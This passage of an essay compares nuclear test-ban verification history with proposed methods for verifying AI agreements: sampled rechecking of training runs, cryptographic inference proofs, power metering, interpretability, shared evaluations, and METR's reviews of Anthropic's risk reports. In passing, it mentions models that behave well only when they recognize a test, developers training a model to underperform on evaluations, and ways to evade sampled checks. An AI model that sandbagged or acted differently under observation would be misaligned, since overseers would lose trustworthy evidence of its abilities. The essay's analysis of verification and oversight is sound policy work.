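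The 1988 experiment in which the superpowers measured explosions at each other's test sites is another popular precedent. Milton credits it with a key role in the development and adoption of nuclear verification, and *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) cites it as evidence that adversaries can work on such tools together. It does show that, but it took place 14 years after the two countries signed the treaty it was meant to help verify, so it is poor evidence that joint testing leads quickly to an agreement.

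AMC Insights (2026), a publication from Uppsala University in Sweden, proposes a monitoring network for AI that borrows from the test-ban system. The network would collect data on power grids, chip exports and cloud computing, and anomalies in chip use would automatically trigger inspections. Under the test-ban treaty, a country has to request an inspection, and AMC Insights assumes that states will hesitate to accuse a country with a powerful ally. An automatic trigger avoids this problem, but someone still has to decide how unusual a signal must be to set it off. The faint signals recorded near China's test site in 2020 show how difficult that decision can be, even after decades of research.

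Baker's 2023 study found a good record of compliance with test bans, with no significant known violations except possibly the Vela incident of 1979, when a satellite recorded a flash that may have come from a secret test. The study appeared before the American accusation against China in 2026. Other researchers prefer a different nuclear comparison. Krawec's *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (2026) examines the inspections that keep civilian nuclear material from going into weapons. Counting chips is more like these inspections than like listening for explosions.

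Amodo names Vela and the 1988 experiment as inspirations and calls for the same ambition. Neither Amodo nor Daley discusses what Vela did for earthquake science or whether AI verification could bring a similar benefit.

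## What civilian payoff could AI verification research have?

Some tools for checking compliance with an AI agreement would be useful even if no state ever signed one. A method that detects when a developer has altered a training run can also detect a defective chip, and a hospital may want the same security features that an arms inspector would. But a by-product can be valuable without helping the research that produced it, as happened with the soldering machine developed for the Vela satellites.

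### Four tests from the seismic case

Earthquake science was more closely tied to test detection. The same records served both purposes, because a film from Kevo might show the P wave of an earthquake or a bomb, and seismologists read both the same way. The United States could release the records, and it sold copies to anyone who wanted them. Outsiders used the copies for first-rate work, including Lynn Sykes's on transform faults and Otto Nuttli's on the yields of Soviet bombs.

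The last test is whether anyone would have a reason to pay even without a treaty. The network did badly on this test because no civilian agency would take over its whole budget.

AI verification research could pass all four tests and still not be funded. ARPA cut seismic research in the same years that research was helping to confirm plate tectonics. But passing the tests would make it more likely that people outside governments and AI companies learn the subject well enough to contradict both. Five kinds of research seem like plausible candidates.

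| Candidate | What a verifier would learn | Who else could use it |
|---|---|---|
| Rechecking parts of a computation | Whether the developer trained the model as declared | Developers with faulty chips, customers who suspect a substituted model |
| Secure chips and cryptographic proofs | Which model or program ran, without seeing its contents | Hospitals, banks and other owners of private data |
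| Metering of computing and power | Whether the declared work accounts for everything the chips did | Grid planners and economists |
| Reading a model's internal activity | Whether a model has abilities or aims that ordinary tests miss | Scientists who study learning |
| Identical tests at many institutions | What a model can do, and how reliably | Buyers, researchers and regulators |

### Rechecking parts of a computation

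*SciCheck* (2026), which proposes a way to verify training, explains why a verifier cannot simply repeat a training run and compare the results. Training begins from random numbers, so two honest runs with different starting numbers end with different but equally valid weights. The verifier instead has to check whether the developer's record looks like one from a genuine run. Under *SciCheck*, the developer posts a blueprint covering the data, the model's design and the settings before training starts. The verifier later runs statistical tests on the developer's snapshots and repeats some short segments between them.

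Repeating segments costs much less than repeating the run. Suppose a developer altered 1 per cent of the segments, perhaps by training on data it had not declared. If the verifier repeats 300 segments chosen at random, then

chance of finding at least one altered segment = 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95 per cent

In a run of 100,000 segments, this takes 0.3 per cent of the original computing power. The developer must commit to all the snapshots before learning which segments the verifier will choose. Otherwise, it could follow the rules in those segments and break them in others.

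The calculation depends only on the fraction of segments that are wrong, not on whether a person or a machine caused the errors. The same 300 checks therefore have a 95 per cent chance of finding a hardware fault that corrupts 1 per cent of the segments. Similarly, comparing neighbouring stations could expose reversed wires in a seismograph, whether or not somebody had swapped them on purpose.

Developers have good reason to look for such faults. In silent data corruption, a defective chip produces a wrong result without any error message. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) attributes most cases in large training runs to hidden defects that cause errors only under certain conditions or after long use. It found that a model's measured error on its training data could look almost normal while its weights drifted away from those that fault-free chips would have produced,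 so a developer who watched only that measure might never notice. *TrainSDC* (2026) points out that larger models need more chips and longer runs, which gives faults more chances to do harm. It lists checks on selected computations among the existing defences.

Random checks would miss the rarest faults, though. Each segment starts from the developer's own snapshot, so after a single error all the later segments still pass, even if the error spoiled the rest of the run. If one segment in 100,000 is wrong, 300 checks have a 0.3 per cent chance of finding it. A small error may also fall within the tolerance for honest rounding, and *TrainSDC* warns that an error's initial size is a poor guide to the damage it does later. The verifier should repeat the segments on different chips, since the original ones might repeat the mistake.

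Knowing how often chips make errors by accident would also help a verifier judge a mismatch. Suppose ordinary faults affect one segment in 10,000. In a sample of 300 segments, the verifier would expect 0.03 mismatches, and the chance of three or more would be about 4 in a million if the faults were independent. Separate faults would therefore be an unlikely explanation for three mismatches, although one defective machine might have caused them all. Published fault rates would help AI verifiers as earthquake catalogues helped test detection, by describing the innocent events that look like violations.

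Customers want similar checks on the models they rent. A company that sells access to a large model could save money by running a smaller or compressed one instead, and *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) notes that a provider might also do this unintentionally. *DiFR* (2025) offers a check for models whose weights are public. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word) and uses a random number to choose one. If the customer and the provider use the same sequence of random numbers, a trusted copy of the model should choose nearly the same tokens as the provider's copy. The provider does no extra work, and the customer needs to check only a sample of the replies.

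Such a check can catch honest mistakes as well as fraud. *DiFR* recounts Anthropic's disclosure of a bug that had kept its service from choosing the most likely tokens, made the replies substantially worse, and gone unnoticed for weeks.

The task is harder for a customer who does not know the provider's settings. *API-TAIL* (2026) considers a provider that uses a cheaper model for only a small fraction of its replies. Honest providers also differ in how much randomness they allow and what hidden instructions they add, and they usually do not disclose these choices. An auditor who compares every provider with one reference copy will mistake some of these differences for substitution, much as analysts who applied the Nevada formula to Kazakhstan mistook a difference in rock for a larger bomb.

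All of this works best with models that anyone can download. Outside auditors of the leading commercial models typically see only what an ordinary user sees, according to *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026). The training runs that matter most to a treaty are even more secret, and this is the biggest difference from seismology. A university can record an earthquake in another country without anyone's permission because seismic waves cross borders, but it cannot record a company's training run from a distance.

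Scher and Thiergart expect a verifier to repeat segments of a developer's runs inside a data centre that both sides trust. They think this could become feasible in one to five years. University researchers could develop the method on open models and publish all their findings, including ways to defeat it. But the records of runs covered by a treaty would stay with the developer and the verifier, so outsiders could not use them to challenge an accusation.

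### Secure chips and proofs that reveal nothing else

A developer that will not release a record may still be able to prove something about it. The proof is useful only if checking it takes much less work than the original computation. A simple example shows how this is possible.

Language models spend most of their time multiplying large tables of numbers, called matrices. Suppose somebody claims that A × B = C, where each matrix has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns. Multiplying A by B in the ordinary way takes about a billion multiplications. A checker can instead pick a random column r of 1,000 zeros and ones, and test whether

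A × (B × r) = C × r

This takes about 3 million. If C is wrong, each test catches the error at least half the time, so 20 tests with fresh random columns leave less than one chance in a million of accepting a wrong answer.

Cryptographers have developed far more elaborate checks of this general kind, which can also keep some of the numbers secret. In November 2026 Anthropic published a prototype called FlashProve. With FlashProve, the company running a model first commits to the model's weights. It can then attach to each reply a proof that the committed model produced it, without revealing the weights. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) suggests uses from consumer products to internal security, and says the proofs could also help verify compliance with rules on the pace of AI development.

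The proofs still take a lot of computation. The team tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, a 400-billion-weight model that Meta lets people download. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports that one Nvidia H100 chip can handle about 110 tokens a second. The proof for a 1,024-token request is almost 19 megabytes, and checking it takes about 21 seconds on a single processor thread. Per chip, the overhead is about 72 times the computation needed to run the model normally, and 94 times at the heaviest load tested.

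Hardly anyone would pay that for every reply. But if customers could demand proofs for one reply in a thousand, and choose which ones after the provider had answered, the extra cost would be roughly

0.001 × 72 = 0.072, or about 7 per cent

The proofs would be most useful to a treaty because an outside evaluator could confirm that a company is serving the same model the evaluator tested. That would make it much harder to submit a weaker model for testing, though a developer could still train the real one to do badly on the tests. The proofs also cover only the use of a model, so they cannot show how the company trained it or what the company's other chips are doing.

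FlashProve protects the company's weights from the patient, but it does not protect the patient's medical records, because whoever runs the model sees the patient's question. A hospital that wants to hide its records from a cloud provider needs confidential computing, which some chips already support. A verifier could use the same technology to run an agreed test on secret weights.

Several groups might pay for this candidate. Baker and colleagues note that some security features of this type are already common in AI chips because they protect against hackers. They also think chipmakers have a reason to want verification itself. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips to more than a dozen countries. If it could check how buyers use each chip, it might be able to replace some blanket bans and let companies sell more.

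With so much private money available, public funding might just replace what Anthropic or Nvidia would have spent anyway, and the resulting experts might all work for companies that a treaty would restrain. Vela Uniform faced less of this problem because few businesses needed better records of distant earthquakes. FlashProve is a mixed case. Four of its eight authors were Anthropic staff or fellows, and the other four worked at the Swiss university EPFL or at MIT. Anyone can download the code and look for flaws in it.

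The team used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to show that the protocol is sound. But the design exists as a paper, a Lean version and working code, and Anthropic does not promise that all three agree, so somebody has to compare them by hand. Public money would probably do the most good if it paid people outside the companies to find flaws in such systems and publish them, because companies have reason to find their own weaknesses but less reason to tell a rival government about them.

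### Metering computing and power

An electricity meter is a much simpler instrument. Suppose a training run uses 10,000 chips, each drawing 700 watts, for 90 days. Then

energy = 10,000 × 0.7 kilowatts × 2,160 hours ≈ 15 million kilowatt-hours

This is about as much as 1,400 American homes use in a year, even without counting cooling. Grid planners need to know where such loads will appear and how quickly they can change. During training, thousands of chips calculate and then wait for data in unison, so a large data centre's demand can rise and fall by many megawatts within seconds. Economists might use measurements of computing to study how fast different countries or industries are adopting AI, much as they use electricity figures to follow factory output.

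A verifier needs more detail than the grid operator, who can manage with one meter for the whole site, or an economist, who might be content with a total for each quarter. To find undeclared work, a verifier may need readings from each rack or chip. So the civilian users would pay for some of the meters, but probably not for the detailed ones that make verification possible.

Releasing the readings would be difficult as well. Statistics offices often publish totals for an industry while keeping each company's answers confidential, and they could do the same for computing. But a national total can't be used to check whether one data centre broke a limit. The seismic network avoided this trade-off because researchers bought copies of the same films that recorded the nuclear tests.

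Metering could also enable surveillance. A competitor might learn from detailed readings when a company has started training a new model, and a government with a meter on every computer could monitor far more than AI. Baker and colleagues warn that verification without adequate restraint could compromise sensitive information, hinder innovation and centralize power. Among other safeguards, they suggest limiting it to very large projects and requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. The size limit would protect small users. Economists would then learn nothing from metering about how small firms use AI, but that civilian benefit should not be used to justify metering everybody.

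### Reading a model's internal activity

When a language model processes a sentence, each layer of its network produces thousands of numbers, called activations. Researchers record the activations for many sentences and look for patterns that accompany a particular idea, such as a city or a false statement. They then change a pattern, and if the model's output changes too, the pattern probably helps produce that output.

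Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used such methods to study how one of Anthropic's models writes rhyming verse. They found that the model often settled on a rhyming word before it began the line. When they suppressed that word in the activations, the model ended the line differently. They had discovered that a network trained only to predict the next word can learn to plan ahead.

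Of the five candidates, this one's civilian payoff is the most like plate tectonics, because it could explain something basic about the world. Anyone with enough computing power can record the activations of an open model, so university researchers can do first-rate work and share all their data. A science agency would have a reason to fund them even without a treaty.

The value of reading activations for verification is less certain. None of the six main approaches that Baker and colleagues propose involves it. The method might help later, once a verifier has identified a model and wants to know whether it is dangerous. It might show, for example, that a model behaves well only because it recognizes a test. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists as a limitation that such behavior may be more common than the company believes. But a verifier would need access to the model's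 secret weights and evidence that a method developed on an open model still works on a more capable one.

A better understanding of models could speed up AI as well as make it safer. Someone who learns how a model plans may find a way to train the next one to plan better. Work on faulty chips raises a smaller version of the same problem, because developers can use the computing power it saves for more training. The seismograph network's contribution to plate tectonics, by contrast, did not help anyone build a more powerful bomb. A funder could reduce the risk by favouring projects that help verifiers more than developers, such as methods for finding hidden abilities, but could not remove it, since nobody can reliably predict which discoveries will be useful to developers.

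### Identical tests at many institutions

The closest match to the WWSSN would be a group of perhaps 50 universities and institutes that run the same tests on the same models and publish the results. They would have to agree on the version of each model, the wording of each task, the tools and time allowed, and the scoring. Each institution would also test an unchanging reference model with known typical results. An unusual score on it would suggest a fault in that institution's set-up, much as an odd calibration pulse showed that a seismograph had drifted.

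With identical tests, the institutions could combine their results. Suppose a model does something dangerous in 0.1 per cent of its attempts at a task. One institution that runs 300 attempts has a 26 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. For ten institutions with 300 attempts each,

chance of seeing it at least once = 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 95 per cent

If every institution wrote its own version of the task, the results would be harder to combine. Even with a shared task, pooling the results would not correct a mistake common to all of them, such as a task that measures the wrong thing.

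Parts of such a system already exist. In early 2026, METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI models, carried out a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. Except where METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) indicated otherwise, none of the companies had withheld anything important to the report's conclusions. The pilot shows that competing companies will take part in the same assessment, but only METR carried it out, so nobody could compare its results with another organization's.

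METR's June 2026 progress report describes MirrorCode, a task that many institutions could use. METR developed it with the research group Epoch AI. An AI agent has to recreate a complex program without seeing its source code, and agents could already complete some tasks that would take a person weeks. Different institutions should be able to agree on the score, because they can run the copy and the original and compare how the two programs behave.

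If researchers publish a test for AI models, developers may train on it and later scores will be too high, a problem that seismologists don't have with earthquakes. The institutions could keep some tasks secret until they had replaced them, but outsiders would then have to wait to check the results. Companies also withdraw old models, so a researcher who doubts a result from 2026 may find the model gone, whereas a seismologist can still measure a film from 1964. Open models avoid this second problem, and a company could let an archive keep its older closed ones.

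Many organizations would use the results, including hospitals choosing a model, insurers and other AI developers. But they might not share the cost, because once the results were public, each could wait for someone else to pay, as the users of the earthquake data did. Government AI institutes are the most likely source of steady funding, because they need to know what models can do whether or not there is a treaty.

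### What withheld evidence does to outside judgement

METR's review of Anthropic's August risk report shows why it matters whether outsiders can see the evidence. Anthropic had argued that there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. METR gave its assessment that October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm, rather than because of its safeguards or training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the report's methods would detect a higher risk.

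The reviewers had read an internal version with examples that the public version left out, and these examples led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anyone who read only the public report would therefore tend to judge the monitoring too favourably. More readers would not have corrected the error, because they would have lacked the same examples. This would be true even if Anthropic had good reasons for leaving the examples out.

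Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact parts of it, but did neither. The reviewers saw only the internal report, though, and described their work as relatively lightweight. According to the Japanese journalist Akinai Kanehiro (2026), Anthropic then announced on 15 October that it would let six people from METR use its internal tools and systems almost as freely as its own risk team, and that it would have no veto over publication of their risk analysis.

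METR's wider access did not give the public more evidence. Anthropic kept the right to redact confidential information, and in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, explaining that the information "could accelerate other AI developers". METR could publish its main conclusions and list the important evidence it had to leave out, so readers at least know where the gaps are. But METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, which is when a second group of experts would be most useful.

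Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, gives an example of what a public summary can leave out. Anthropic wrote in its public report in August that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. In the internal version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR used figures from that version to calculate a speed-up of 1.97 for one indicator. The public statement was consistent with that figure, but readers could not have known from it whether the speed-up was 1.97 or 1.5.

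METR has questioned some of what Anthropic wrote. In a May review of Anthropic's February report, METR (2026) found that the section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. In November, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk had been low in July, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

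Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is not one, because it has too few staff and Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it grants. Gyges also quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies. METR's two critical reviews suggest some independence, but they cannot settle whether it is a meaningful check, because outsiders cannot examine most of the evidence to see whether METR judged it well.

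During the dispute over Soviet tests, the Air Force's formula was secret too. But civilian seismographs had recorded the waves from the explosions, so Sykes and Nuttli could make their own estimates. AI researchers could do the same only if companies released some raw results, or if outsiders produced their own by testing models the companies have made available. That makes shared tests promising, although they can't show what a company is doing with a model it has not released.

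### How long a payoff would take

Sykes presented his test of Wilson's theory about five years after the first WWSSN station opened, but some payoffs from AI verification could come much sooner. A developer that finds a faulty chip benefits the same day, and *DiFR* already lets customers check open models. Other payoffs, such as a theory of how networks learn, could take as long as plate tectonics did, or longer.

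AI research may not have that much time, and its subject is also changing quickly. Isacks and Oliver's results on the slab beneath Tonga did not go out of date, because the slab is still there. A method for reading the activations of a model from 2026 might fail on one from 2028, and a test that is difficult today may soon be so easy that it no longer distinguishes between models. Methods that sample segments or prove arithmetic should last longer, because the mathematics does not depend on how capable the model is.

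Training people takes years as well. By the time of the public dispute over Soviet yields, the Defense Department had been paying to train seismologists for about 20 years. A student who began a five-year doctorate on AI verification in the autumn of 2026 would finish in 2031. If governments want independent experts before then, they will have to recruit people who already work on computer security, chip reliability or model testing, and pay them to spend part of their time on verification.
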